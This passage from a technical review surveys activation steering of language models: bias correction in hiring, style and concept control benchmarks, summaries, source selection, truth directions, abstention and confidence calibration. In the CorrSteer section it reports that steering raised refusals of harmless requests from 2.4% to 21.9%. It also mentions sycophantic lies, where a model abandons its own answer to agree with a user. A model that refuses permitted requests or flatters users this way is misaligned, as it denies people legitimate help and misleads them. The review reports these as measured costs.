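Studies from 2026 mostly confirm the direction of the bias. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) tested six models on three tasks. All 22 gender biases it detected favoured women, and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured the minority group. Overcorrection in safety training may be the reason, though the study has no direct evidence for this. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a preference for women in five models given Japanese résumés, and telling the models to ignore names and gender did not remove it. *AI Alignment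 Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) also found an advantage for women and Black candidates, but a penalty for disabled ones, which an edit for race and gender does not address. These studies examine the bias, so the evidence that the edit reduces it still comes mainly from Karvonen and Marks.

The direction of the bias varies between models, however. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) audited 14 models and found that the bias had reversed between generations. This is a reason to prefer the midpoint edit to adding a fixed vector. A vector that favours women might correct an older model but make a newer one more biased, while the midpoint edit does not depend on which group the model prefers.

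The direction of the bias can also depend on what the model is deciding. Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, asked five models to estimate salaries for 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions with the same work history. The average estimate for men was 1 to 3% higher in every model, whether it acted as an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Part of the gap came from adjectives and phrases that the researchers had added, such as "technical" for a man and "understanding" for a woman. When the wording was otherwise identical, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate in three of four models. An employer who has equalised interview rates should therefore test salary recommendations separately.

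### When the group should matter

The midpoint edit suits hiring because race and gender should not affect the decision. In a medical assistant, the same edit could hide a patient's sex when it matters for the diagnosis. MMLU covers so many subjects that lower accuracy on a few questions where sex matters would hardly change the average score. A better test would use questions whose correct answer changes with the patient's sex or age.

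With dialect, researchers want the model to use group information. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models continue African American English text in the same dialect or switch to Standard American English. The test forces a choice between the two, so hedging can't improve the score. Steering did better than prompting and fine-tuning on every bias measure in all six models. One measure, based on the probabilities of the two continuations, fell by 7 to 21% with steering and by 3 to 10% with fine-tuning. Even after steering, the models matched the writer's dialect in only 50 to 66% of cases.

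## Controlling style and topic in generated text

A user may ask a language model for an email that is formal, slightly funny and short. The model has to match the requested level of each attribute and still write an email that serves its purpose. *RealControlBench* (2026) points out that it is harder to check whether the output still serves its purpose when a model reasons or uses tools. For example, a knob that shortens the reasoning is useful only if the model still reaches the right answer.

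### AxBench

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, built a benchmark from 500 concepts, which they took from the labels of SAE features for Gemma 2. The model has to answer an ordinary instruction while working the concept into its answer. A second language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it expresses the concept (*c*), how relevant it is to the instruction (*i*) and how fluent it is (*f*). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

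$$O = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

If any rating is 0, the overall score is 0. A fluent, relevant answer scores 1.5 if it only partly expresses the concept and 0 if it leaves the concept out.

For each concept, the researchers tried 14 steering strengths on five instructions and scored the best one on five others. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote an instruction for the concept, which they placed before the user's request. They also tested how well each method detects a concept in text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. These are the results for Gemma 2 9B at layer 20:

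| Method | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.940 | 1.075 |
| Trained vector (ReFT-r1) | 0.966 | 0.630 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.602 |
| Difference of means | 0.955 | 0.322 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.631 | 0.191 |
| SAE feature that best detects the concept | 0.924 | 0.186 |

The average score of 0.191 for SAE features means that at least 81% of the answers got a zero on one or more of the three ratings, because any answer without a zero scores at least 1. For the difference of means, the share was at least 68%. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) gives scores of 0.16 to 0.17 for three unsteered models on 50 AxBench concepts. The set-ups differ, but steering with SAE features may have been barely better than no steering.

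Choosing the feature that best detects the concept raised detection from 0.631 to 0.924 but did not change steering. Zhang and colleagues' conscientiousness feature had the same problem.

The SAE's low score may be partly due to its labels. Wu and colleagues note that the automatic labels tend towards single words and miss more abstract concepts. If a label is wrong, the feature loses points on the benchmark for failing to produce something it never represented.

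### Choosing better SAE features

Arad and colleagues repeated the test using only features with a high output score, their measure of how much a feature raises the probability of its own words. At layer 20 of the same model, a threshold of 0.1 gave a steering score of 0.546, almost three times the original result.

The filter explains only part of the improvement. Without it, their run scored 0.293 instead of 0.191, so more than a quarter of the improvement came from some other difference between the experiments. The filter also drops concepts whose features fail, while the scores for prompting and the other methods cover all 500. The remaining concepts may be easier for every method, and users get no feature for the dropped ones.

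Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select and relabel SAE features, which then scored close to LoRA on the benchmark. This supports the view that AxBench underestimated SAEs, but the method loses one advantage of SAEs, which is that they need no labelled examples. Both results are still well below prompting, which scored about twice as high as the filtered features.

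### The benchmark in late 2026

Other steering methods have caught up with prompting on AxBench. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, began by measuring what a prompt does to a model's activations. They ran the same answer through the model with and without a steering prompt and subtracted the activations. The prompt changed some tokens strongly and others hardly at all, whereas CAA pushes every token equally. They therefore trained an intervention that sets its own strength for each token:

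$$h' = h + \alpha\,\max(0,\ w\cdot h + b)\,z$$

Here *z* is the steering direction, and *w* and *b* determine how strongly to push. With *w* = (0.6, 0.8) and *b* = −3, the activation (2, 1) from the earlier example gets no push, because its component along *w* is only 2. The activation (3, 4) has a component of 5, so it gets a push of 2*αz*.

Their strongest version, A-PSR, does this at every layer. They compared it with published scores for other methods, including HyperSteer, a network that turns a written description of a concept into a steering vector:

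| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Vector at one layer, trained on preferred answers | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |

On the larger model, A-PSR has a small lead over prompting of 0.045, and the prompting score comes from a different study. For comparison, *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) found a difference of 0.047 (confidence interval 0.021 to 0.072) between two trained methods across all 500 concepts on the 2B model. A-PSR's lead is wider on the 2B model, but Heyman and Vandeputte found that the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

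AxBench gives no weight to anything beyond its three ratings. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, tested 23 methods on the same two models and added measures of knowledge, mathematics, safety, social bias and truthfulness. They used one strength per method instead of choosing the best for each concept. For 50 concepts in Gemma 2 2B, the changes from the unsteered model were:

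| Method | Gain in concept | Loss in relevance | Loss in fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Standard prompt | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

A-PSR expressed the concept most strongly but reduced relevance over four times as much as the tailored prompt did. Across both models, every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than that prompt also had larger side effects overall. The difference of means was worse than the prompt on every measure. *One Token Can Be Enough* also describes prompting as competitive with common steering methods, and sometimes better, when text quality is considered.

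Steering can still be useful for text control. The overall measure of side effects gives eleven tests equal weight, and a copywriter may not care whether the model got worse at mathematics. The tailored prompt also expresses the concept at only one strength. A-PSR or LoRA can express it more strongly, but with some side effects.

### Requesting a level

AxBench rewards expressing a concept as clearly as possible, but a user may want only a little humour. *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (Labroo, Sheth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether prompts can produce five levels of an attribute, from none to the maximum. GPT-4.1 compared the texts in pairs to rank them, for instance from least to most humorous. The researchers then calculated the rank correlation between this ranking and the requested levels, which is 1 for a perfect order and 0.9 if two neighbouring levels are swapped.

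They also requested a second attribute at a random level. The table shows the correlations for stories, first with one attribute and then with two:

| Attribute (second attribute) | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour (persuasiveness) | 0.81 → 0.33 | 0.95 → 0.74 | 0.92 → 0.88 |
| Clarity (politeness) | 0.45 → −0.07 | 0.92 → 0.29 | 0.89 → 0.64 |
| Formality (assertiveness) | 0.93 → 0.77 | 1.00 → 0.96 | 0.98 → 0.96 |

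When controlling one attribute, Gemma and Qwen put its levels in nearly perfect order. Adding a second attribute hardly affected formality in those two models but badly disrupted clarity in Gemma, Qwen and Llama. Llama also lost most of its control over humour. Some of this may happen because the attributes conflict, since a very polite sentence often needs extra words that make it less clear. But Qwen controlled humour and persuasiveness together almost as well as humour alone, so a conflict between those attributes can't explain Llama's failure on that pair.

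Labroo and colleagues tested only prompts, but two steering directions could also interfere with each other. Under the linear account, moving along one direction changes the component along another by the distance moved times the cosine between them. If the cosine between formality and humour is 0.3, increasing formality by 5 would raise the humour component by 1.5. A developer could correct for that overlap, but only if the model's behaviour follows the components as closely as the linear account predicts. Running the same five-level test with two steering vectors would show whether it does.

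Rank correlation also ignores the size of the steps. Levels 0 to 3 could all sound nearly the same, with a sudden jump at level 4, and the order would still be perfect. One way to get a finer scale is classifier-free guidance, which combines the model's next-token probabilities with and without the instruction:

$$p_\alpha(y) \propto p_{\text{without}}(y)^{\,1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{with}}(y)^{\,\alpha}$$

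Suppose the next word is either "you" or "thou", and an instruction to write like Shakespeare raises the probability of "thou" from 10% to 50%. At *α* = 0.5 the formula gives 25%, at 1 it gives 50%, the same as with the instruction alone, and at 2 it gives 90%. The drawback is that the model has to run twice for every token.

*DIAL* (2026) trains a small network to imitate this effect in one run by editing the activations at a single layer. On Gemma 2 9B, the rating for concept expression rose steadily from 0.20 at *α* = 0.5 to 1.42 at *α* = 2, and matched ordinary prompting, at 1.29, when *α* was 1.5. Telling the model in the prompt to follow the instruction at a given level from 0 to 2 did not produce comparable control. Prompts did well in the five-level test, but that test measured only order, used newer models and spelled out the requested levels in detailed templates.

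*DIAL* is the best evidence here for graded control of text. It scored 1.059 overall on AxBench, against 1.049 for prompting in the same experiment, and combining the two scored 1.198. However, it is not quite a functional knob, because its network computes a new direction for every token, which leaves no single direction to inspect, and its training covered only positive levels. It can weaken an instruction to be formal, but it has no setting that makes the text informal.

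### From a broad trait to an exact word

Requests also differ in how specific they are. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested this with SteerEval, a benchmark covering personality, sentiment and features of language. Each has three levels. For autonomy, the broad request is to sound autonomous, the next is to do so by describing self-directed choices, and the most specific is to use the word "self-authored". A language model rates the answers from 0 to 4 for concept, relevance and fluency, and the harmonic mean again combines the ratings. Averaged over the three domains, the scores for Gemma 2 9B were:

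| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on preferred answers | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

For broad traits, steering with a simple difference of means worked as well as prompting. It was slightly worse at controlling the manner of expression and almost never produced the exact wording. This helps explain steering's poor scores on AxBench, which takes its concepts from SAE feature labels, because those labels tend to describe narrow concepts. Steering would probably have scored much better on broader ones.

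How well steering compares with prompting on broad traits depends partly on the quality of the prompt. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding three examples to the prompt raised its score for broad traits from 2.85 to 3.33, while steering with the difference of means scored 2.68. Xu and colleagues also tested one concept at a time in single replies, so their results don't cover combinations of concepts or long conversations.

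Pushing every token equally probably explains the failure on exact wording. "Self-authored" should appear once, where it fits the sentence. A push strong enough to produce the word there also favours it everywhere else, and a weaker push may never produce it. With a prompt, the model can place the word where it fits. Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that prompts affect some tokens far more than others fits this explanation.

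A similar limit applies to formatting instructions. On IFEval, which automatically checks whether a model follows such instructions, Gemma 2 9B satisfied at most 53.8% of the prompts with *DIAL* alone, compared with 72.8% with prompting. Combining the two at *α* = 1 raised this to 76.9%. Heyman and Vandeputte used another version of the test, in which the same model followed 85.7% of the instructions with prompting. Adding their single-layer intervention raised this to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence, although in Mistral 7B coherence fell from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100.

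### Steering summaries

Summaries are a practical test of steering because the source document limits what the model may write. A more positive summary is useless if it invents good news. Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2026), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, used difference-of-means vectors to steer the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries. They computed each vector from 100 pairs of texts and tested thirteen models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, on chats, news and scientific articles.

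Topic, sentiment and readability responded well. Toxicity hardly changed until the steering was strong enough to ruin the text, probably because safety training had taught the models to avoid it. For news summaries by the smallest Llama model, the average scores were:

| Property | Steering −2 | Steering −1 | Prompt against | Neutral prompt | Prompt for | Steering +1 | Steering +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
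| Focus on topic | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Positive sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Difficulty (simpler is lower) | 6.69 | 6.52 | 7.19 | 6.00 | 5.00 | 4.94 | 5.40 |
| Toxicity | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |

Steering shifts sentiment over a much wider range than prompting does, and the shift is steady in both directions. Steering's effect on readability is less regular. Steering at +1 makes the text simpler, but +2 makes it harder again, and the variation between summaries more than doubles.

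Quality fell substantially in all models at strengths above about 2. Braun and colleagues describe the decline in two stages. At first the summaries remain fluent, but the model invents facts that suit the steering, such as happy events that the article doesn't mention. At higher strengths it repeats words associated with the direction. The first stage is more dangerous to a reader because the text still looks normal. Steering sentiment produced more invented facts than steering readability. This makes sense because a writer can simplify an article without changing what happened.

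The researchers identified the invented details by reading summaries. Their automatic quality scores mostly measure repetition, predictability and similarity to a reference summary, so one false sentence might barely change them. Those scores are therefore not enough to choose a safe strength for summaries. Checking each claim against the source would be better.

Side effects on the other measured properties were rare. Steering towards toxicity made summaries more negative, but steering sentiment did not make them more toxic. Pausing the steering whenever the activations were past the average positive example reduced the damage to quality but also weakened the effect.

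Steering gave stronger control than prompting in small models, but the two were about equal in large ones. Prompts had almost no effect on quality at any model size. Since prompting improved more with scale, results from small open models probably overstate how useful steering would be in today's largest models.

Combining steering with prompting gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, a steering strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt moved sentiment about as far as a strength of 1.5 without one. But the combination also degrades the summaries more at high strengths. For topic in one Qwen model, it reduced similarity to the reference summaries more than steering alone did, especially at strengths above 1. Adding a prompt helps because it allows weaker steering, and adding one without lowering the strength may make the summary worse.

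### Measured and unmeasured advantages

The strongest argument for a knob is that its strength can be adjusted continuously. Measurements from both the summaries and *DIAL* support this, at least for sentiment, concepts and personas. A knob can also control an attribute that the user could not easily name. *DimSteer* (2026), a writing tool, has the model write several answers to a prompt, finds the main directions in which their activations vary, and presents these as controls. The paper warns that a direction may not correspond to any real stylistic concept, so the user has to try a control to learn what it does.

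By design, steering also takes up no space in the prompt. This saves little when steering replaces a one-sentence instruction, but more when it replaces a long prompt full of examples. *DIAL* retained 96 to 99% of the base model's throughput in one common serving system.

Whether steering keeps its effect over long text is much less certain. A steering vector acts on every new token, while an instruction at the start of a conversation can lose influence as the conversation grows. *DIAL* reports that steering has an advantage over several turns for this reason, although its training covered only single replies. AxBench can't resolve the question because it limits answers to 128 tokens, and Braun and colleagues limited summaries to 300.

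Simple vectors have these advantages, but their lower scores are well established. Closing the gap has required trained interventions, which bring back some of the effort that steering was supposed to avoid. Simple vectors need few examples. Yang and colleagues found that the difference of means keeps much of its effect with only a handful, whereas A-PSR needs more data to approach its full performance. *DIAL* needs a separate network for each model, but training one for Gemma 2 9B took only about four hours on a single GPU, and the trained network accepts new instructions without further training.

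Access is a harder limit, since users of a commercial model can steer it only if the provider exposes the activations or offers steering as a service. A prompt is the sensible choice for someone who wants one formal email. Steering makes more sense for a developer with an open model who needs the same broad style in thousands of texts and has time to test how strongly to apply it.

### Models with built-in concepts

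A developer can build named concepts into a model instead of searching for directions in a finished one. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, which writes by filling in masked text. All its predictions pass through a layer of concepts, and the score of each possible token is a linear function of the concepts' activations. Turning a concept up or down therefore has a known effect on those scores at each step.

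*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) reports the company's own test on 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Adding a concept raised the average concept rating from 0.015 to 0.783, while the quality rating fell 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371. The post also shows the model mixing several concepts and continuing a complaint about a landlord with the concept of tenancy law suppressed, but these are individual examples.

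The combined score of 0.997 is not comparable to prompting's 1.075 on AxBench, because Guide Labs averaged two ratings instead of three and used different concepts and a different judge. Guide Labs also reports no prompting baseline. Steerling-8B has not been trained to follow instructions, so a fair comparison would need either an instruction-trained version or prompts written as text for the model to continue.

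## Steering towards accurate answers

Zhang and colleagues also suggested using knobs to make a model's output more reliable. For factual questions, a developer could steer the model towards a different answer, use its activations to warn that an answer is doubtful, or intervene to find out why an answer was wrong. The evidence is strongest for warnings, because activations often predict fairly well whether an answer is right. Steering can also change answers, but mostly by changing which source the model relies on or how often it declines to answer.

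### Choosing between a text and memory

Minder and colleagues gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" The right answer is London if the user wants the model to follow the text, and Paris if they want it to rely on what it learned in training. Ordinary requests can also differ in which source the model should use. A summary of a newspaper opinion piece should follow the article, while a list of criticisms of the piece should draw on other knowledge.

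Each prompt also told the model either to listen only to the text or to ignore it. A question *q* with its text *c* counted as correct only if the model gave the right answer under both instructions:

$$\text{PairAcc} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(q,c)\in S} \mathbb{1}[\text{text answer when told to listen}]\cdot\mathbb{1}[\text{memory answer when told to ignore}]$$

A model that always follows the text scores 0% on this measure, although half of its answers are right. A model that gets each version right 90% of the time, with independent errors, scores 81%.

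The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task, then looked for the layers that determine which source the model uses. They ran two prompts that differed only in the instruction and copied the outputs of some attention layers at the last token from one run into the other. Testing every combination of 32 layers would take more than four billion trials, so they used a search whose compute grows in proportion to the number of layers. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer in either direction. But the answer from the text stayed unlikely until after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to record which source to use and later layers seem to retrieve the answer.

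### Learning a single direction

To find out whether one direction carries the choice, Minder and colleagues trained a vector *u* of length one at layer 16. They used the same swap as Nguyen and Tan's race experiment, but between a prompt *t* and a prompt *s* that differed only in the instruction. Their subspace had one dimension instead of 500, so the projection was a rank-1 matrix:

$$P = uu^{\top}$$

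Training leaves the model's weights fixed and adjusts *u* until the swap produces the answer *a<sub>s</sub>* that belongs to the other instruction:

$$J(P) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log \tilde p\,(a_{s_n}\mid t_n;\,P,\,s_n)$$

Here *p̃* is the model's probability after the swap. This procedure selects a direction by its effect on the output, whereas a difference of means only separates two groups of activations.

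To use *u* as a knob, the researchers removed the instruction from the prompt and set the component along *u* to a fixed value, +6 to favor the text and −6 to favor memory. This gave 83% pair accuracy in the fine-tuned model, compared with 95% for written instructions. If errors are independent, 83% pair accuracy corresponds to about 91% accuracy on each version of a question.

The same vector also worked in models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. The ordinary instruct model reached 73% with it, far more than with written instructions. The base model, which has had no training in following instructions, did better than the steered fine-tuned model when the prompt contained ten worked examples. Without examples it scored 0%, which Minder and colleagues attribute to the missing training. The vector only changes which source a model answers from, so it can't help a model that doesn't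 treat the prompt as a question to answer.

Across versions of Llama, performance on the task correlated at 0.908 with how far apart the two instructions placed the activations along *u*. Together with the interventions, this correlation is good evidence that the models use this dimension to make the choice. The researchers found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. The knob worked best when the model could copy its answer from the text. It worked less well on arithmetic when the text changed only one step, for instance by stating that 5 + 1 = 8, and the model had to calculate the rest.

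### Newer directions for the same choice

Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, obtained a direction without training. They subtracted the mean activation for questions with a false passage from the mean for the same questions alone. In their comparison on the NQ-Swap dataset, a reply counted only if it contained one of the two answers and not the other. The table shows the percentage of memory answers when steering towards memory, then the percentage of text answers when steering towards the text:

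| Model | Memory: none | Minder and colleagues | Lou and colleagues | Text: none | Minder and colleagues | Lou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.7 | 53.5 | 56.8 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.5 | 50.8 | 54.6 | 36.7 | 46.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 32.8 | 58.6 | 80.9 | 52.6 | 60.7 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 42.2 | 52.1 | 59.0 | 45.8 | 54.6 | 60.2 |

The simpler method did better in every case, although control was far from complete. When steered towards memory, Llama still gave no clear memory answer in over 40% of its replies.

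The knowledge selection direction may have less to do with conflict than its name suggests. Lou and colleagues built comparison directions from passages that agreed with the model or were irrelevant to the question. Their cosine similarity to the original direction was 0.875 to 0.899. On one dataset, they raised the share of answers that came from the model's memory from 16% to 73% and 74%, compared with 87% for the original. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from a general difference between prompts with a passage and prompts without one.

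Steering also lowered accuracy when no passage conflicted with the models' memory. On questions that the unsteered models always answered correctly, steering towards memory reduced accuracy to between 81% and 98%, depending on the dataset, and steering towards the text reduced it to between 86% and 92%. A direction that only selected memory over a conflicting passage should not have changed these answers.

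How strongly a model has learned a fact probably also matters. *That's Deprecated!* (2025) tested the same choice in code generation and found that steering towards the prompt worked better on a task that needed knowledge the models had probably seen less often in training.

### Knowing which source to trust

Following the chosen source makes an answer true only if that source is right. Lou and colleagues steered Llama towards documents found by a search, which raised its score on the RGB benchmark from 62% to 82%. But RGB supplies deliberately false documents and rewards the model for following them, so this gain doesn't show that the answers became more accurate. On CRAG, where the passages come from ordinary retrieval and may be outdated or only partly relevant, the score rose from 23.7% to 25.8%.

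Suppose a model's memory is right on 60% of questions and the retrieved passage on 80%, independently of each other. Always using the passage gives 80% accuracy. Choosing a correct source whenever there is one gives 92%, the maximum, because both sources are wrong on the other 8% of questions. The knob can switch the model between sources, but a person or another system has to decide which one to use for each question.

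Models make this choice poorly without special training. In *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025), Qwen2.5-7B answered 65.7% of questions correctly when the retrieved text was right and 13.5% when it was wrong. Reinforcement learning on an equal mix of good and bad texts raised these figures to 75.1% and 43.9%. When only 1% of the training texts were bad, accuracy with wrong texts was only 17.3%. A model trained to judge its sources could in principle set the knob itself, which Minder and colleagues list as future work.

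### Directions for truth

A direction for truth would avoid the problem of choosing a source. In 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported that language models represent true and false statements linearly, and Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced Inference-Time Intervention, which steers a model towards truthful answers. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports that this method raised Llama 2 7B Chat's multiple-choice score from 49.5 to 56.5 on Natural Questions and from 61.2 to 66.5 on TriviaQA. The score reflects how much probability the model gives to true answers. These gains are useful, but the model only rated answers supplied by the test, so the scores do not measure whether it would write more true answers of its own or how often it would decline to answer.

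Later work found that some truth directions apply to more kinds of statement than others. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on five kinds of statement, such as definitions, facts about the world and facts about fictional worlds. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others. But these probes did little better than chance on sycophantic lies, where the model gives up its own answer to agree with a user. They scored about 0.55, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

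Training on all the datasets together produced a direction that detected every kind of falsehood, but steering with it slightly lowered the model's confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering with directions for particular domains raised it. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), directions learned from simple factual recall worked on similar tasks but did much worse on harder tasks that involved counting facts or multi-step arithmetic.

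### Declining to answer

Some false answers occur when a model should have said it didn't know. In 2024, Ferrando and colleagues found SAE features that indicate whether a model recognises a person or thing. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) summarises a related mechanism that Lindsey and colleagues described in 2025. By default, a model declines to answer, but features for known entities suppress the refusal. If those features fire on a name the model barely knows, it may invent an answer.

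Itai and colleagues built a direction for missing knowledge from 64 pairs of questions that differed only in whether the thing they asked about was real. For example, one question asks who wrote *Pride and Prejudice*, and its partner asks the same about an invented novel. Adding the direction to Qwen3-4B made it decline more questions about invented things, but also more questions it could have answered. They measured only refusals, so the results do not show whether the remaining answers were more accurate.

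Refusals for safety are partly linked to refusals for lack of knowledge. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the direction for refusing harmful requests, the model invented an actress for a film character it had previously said it didn't recall. Steering a model to refuse fewer harmless requests could therefore make it hallucinate more.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, reported refusals and accuracy together. They gave Gemma 3 27B 500 factual questions with four answers and an option to decline. Their confidence direction came from the difference between correct answers given with high and low confidence. Multiplying the share of questions answered by the accuracy on them gives approximate results for all the questions:

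| Steering | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly towards low confidence | 20% | 14% | 66.5% |
| Strongly towards high confidence | 50% | 43% | 7% |

Accuracy on the questions answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7% as confidence rose. Moving from the lowest confidence setting to the highest added 30 right answers and 29 wrong ones per 100 questions. The direction therefore strongly controls how often the model answers, but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones. The high setting would suit a quiz with no penalty for wrong answers. For medical questions, the low setting would prevent more errors, though it would also withhold many correct answers.

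### CorrSteer

Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *CorrSteer*, tried to improve accuracy directly by selecting SAE features that go with success. They ran a model on scored tasks and calculated the correlation between each feature's activation during the answer and whether the answer was right. The main version takes the best feature from each layer. It adds that feature's direction, scaled by the feature's average activation on correct answers. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

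| Test | No steering | CorrSteer | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 52.2% | 55.5% | 55.8% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 30.4% | 30.9% | 35.3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual answers) | 3.8% | 3.7% | not tested |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 54.4% | 40.3% | 47.0% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests refused) | 46.6% | 73.8% | not tested |

On MMLU, steering produced about the same net gain in correct answers as fine-tuning, with fewer side effects. It turned 697 wrong answers into right ones and 182 right answers into wrong ones, so 21% of the changes were harmful. Fine-tuning changed three times as many answers, and 41% of those changes were harmful.

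However, much of the MMLU gain may come from the format of the answers. In one run, forcing the unsteered model to choose A, B, C or D raised its score from 52.2% to 55.4%, while CorrSteer reached 56.3%. Cho and colleagues argue that format explains little of the gain, because steering without the features for punctuation and code still gave 55.1%. But that is no better than the unsteered model with a forced choice, and the remaining features could also have made valid answers more common. Scores stayed flat on SimpleQA, where the model has to write the answer itself, which also supports the format explanation. Cho and colleagues conclude that the method strengthens existing behaviour and does not add knowledge.

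Steering did more harm on other tasks. The average for GSM8K came from three runs with a standard deviation of 24 points, so the same procedure could leave mathematics nearly intact or ruin it. A single fixed push is probably a poor fit for reasoning that needs something different at each step. In Cho and colleagues' test of different strengths, the share of harmless requests refused rose from 2.4% without steering to 21.9% at the normal strength, although they describe unnecessary refusals as low. Part of the safety gain therefore comes from refusing more requests of all kinds.

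### Warning that an answer is doubtful

Even when steering can't correct an answer, the activations may show that it is likely to be wrong. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on activations from every layer and combined their results. The detectors classified about 94% of cases correctly on HaluEval's question-answering task, but only 68% of 100 test examples on FAVA, where the task is to decide whether a longer text contains any hallucination.

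Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, used such a signal to correct the confidence a model reports. They trained a probe to predict how often a model would solve a problem over 50 attempts. In Qwen2.5-7B, readings along the probe's direction correlated at 0.80 with actual success. The direction for stated confidence was nearly perpendicular to the probe's direction (cosine below 0.04). The model's activations thus contained a good estimate of its chances of success, but its stated confidence hardly reflected it.

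Their method steers stated confidence towards the probe's estimate. In Mistral 7B, for instance, a coefficient of −0.75 lowered the average confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 23%. A problem with an estimated 23% chance of success would therefore need a coefficient of about −0.75. If *g* gives the average confidence at each coefficient and *ĉ<sub>q</sub>* is the probe's estimate for question *q*, the coefficient is

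$$\alpha_q = g^{-1}(\hat c_q)$$

On mathematics problems, steering reduced calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success, from 14.9 to 3.7 points in Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 in Qwen. The models stated their confidence in a separate run, so steering did not change their solutions. When they solved the problem and rated their confidence in the same run, steering reduced accuracy.

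These are the best results here for making a model's output more trustworthy, but it is unclear how much the steering contributes. A developer could instead show the user the probe's estimate, which would avoid running the model a second time and averaging 50 steered ratings. Miao and Ungar did not compare their method against that option. The method also needs questions with checkable answers to train the probe, and they tested it only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

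### Diagnosing overconfidence

An intervention can also help explain why a model is so sure of a wrong answer. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They replaced the model's wrong answer with the right one, left the rest of the prompt unchanged, and traced which components accounted for the change in confidence.

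In Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.2 3B, removing 3,000 of the more than 500,000 connections between components eliminated 74 to 79% of the models' preference for high over low ratings. Eight of Qwen's ten most important components on one dataset were also among the top ten on two others. These findings explain the models' confidence in fairly fine detail, but not their factual errors. The search for these connections used only cases where the true answer made the model less confident, so other kinds of overconfidence may have different causes.

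Steering the ten components lowered the calibration error on PopQA, a set of factual questions, from 49 to 11 points in Qwen and from 57 to 2 in Llama. The result for Llama looks almost perfect, but a model can achieve a low calibration error without telling good answers from bad ones. If it is right 20% of the time and always reports 20% confidence, its calibration error is zero. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, is then

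$$0.2\times(1-0.2)^2 + 0.8\times(0-0.2)^2 = 0.16$$

The steered Llama had a Brier score of 0.161, and its unsteered scores are consistent with an accuracy of about 20%, so it may have been giving nearly every answer the same low rating. Slightly weaker steering gave a better Brier score of 0.146 with a calibration error of 6 points. The setting with the lowest calibration error was therefore probably not the most useful for identifying which answers to doubt.

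## Why a direction works on some inputs and fails on others

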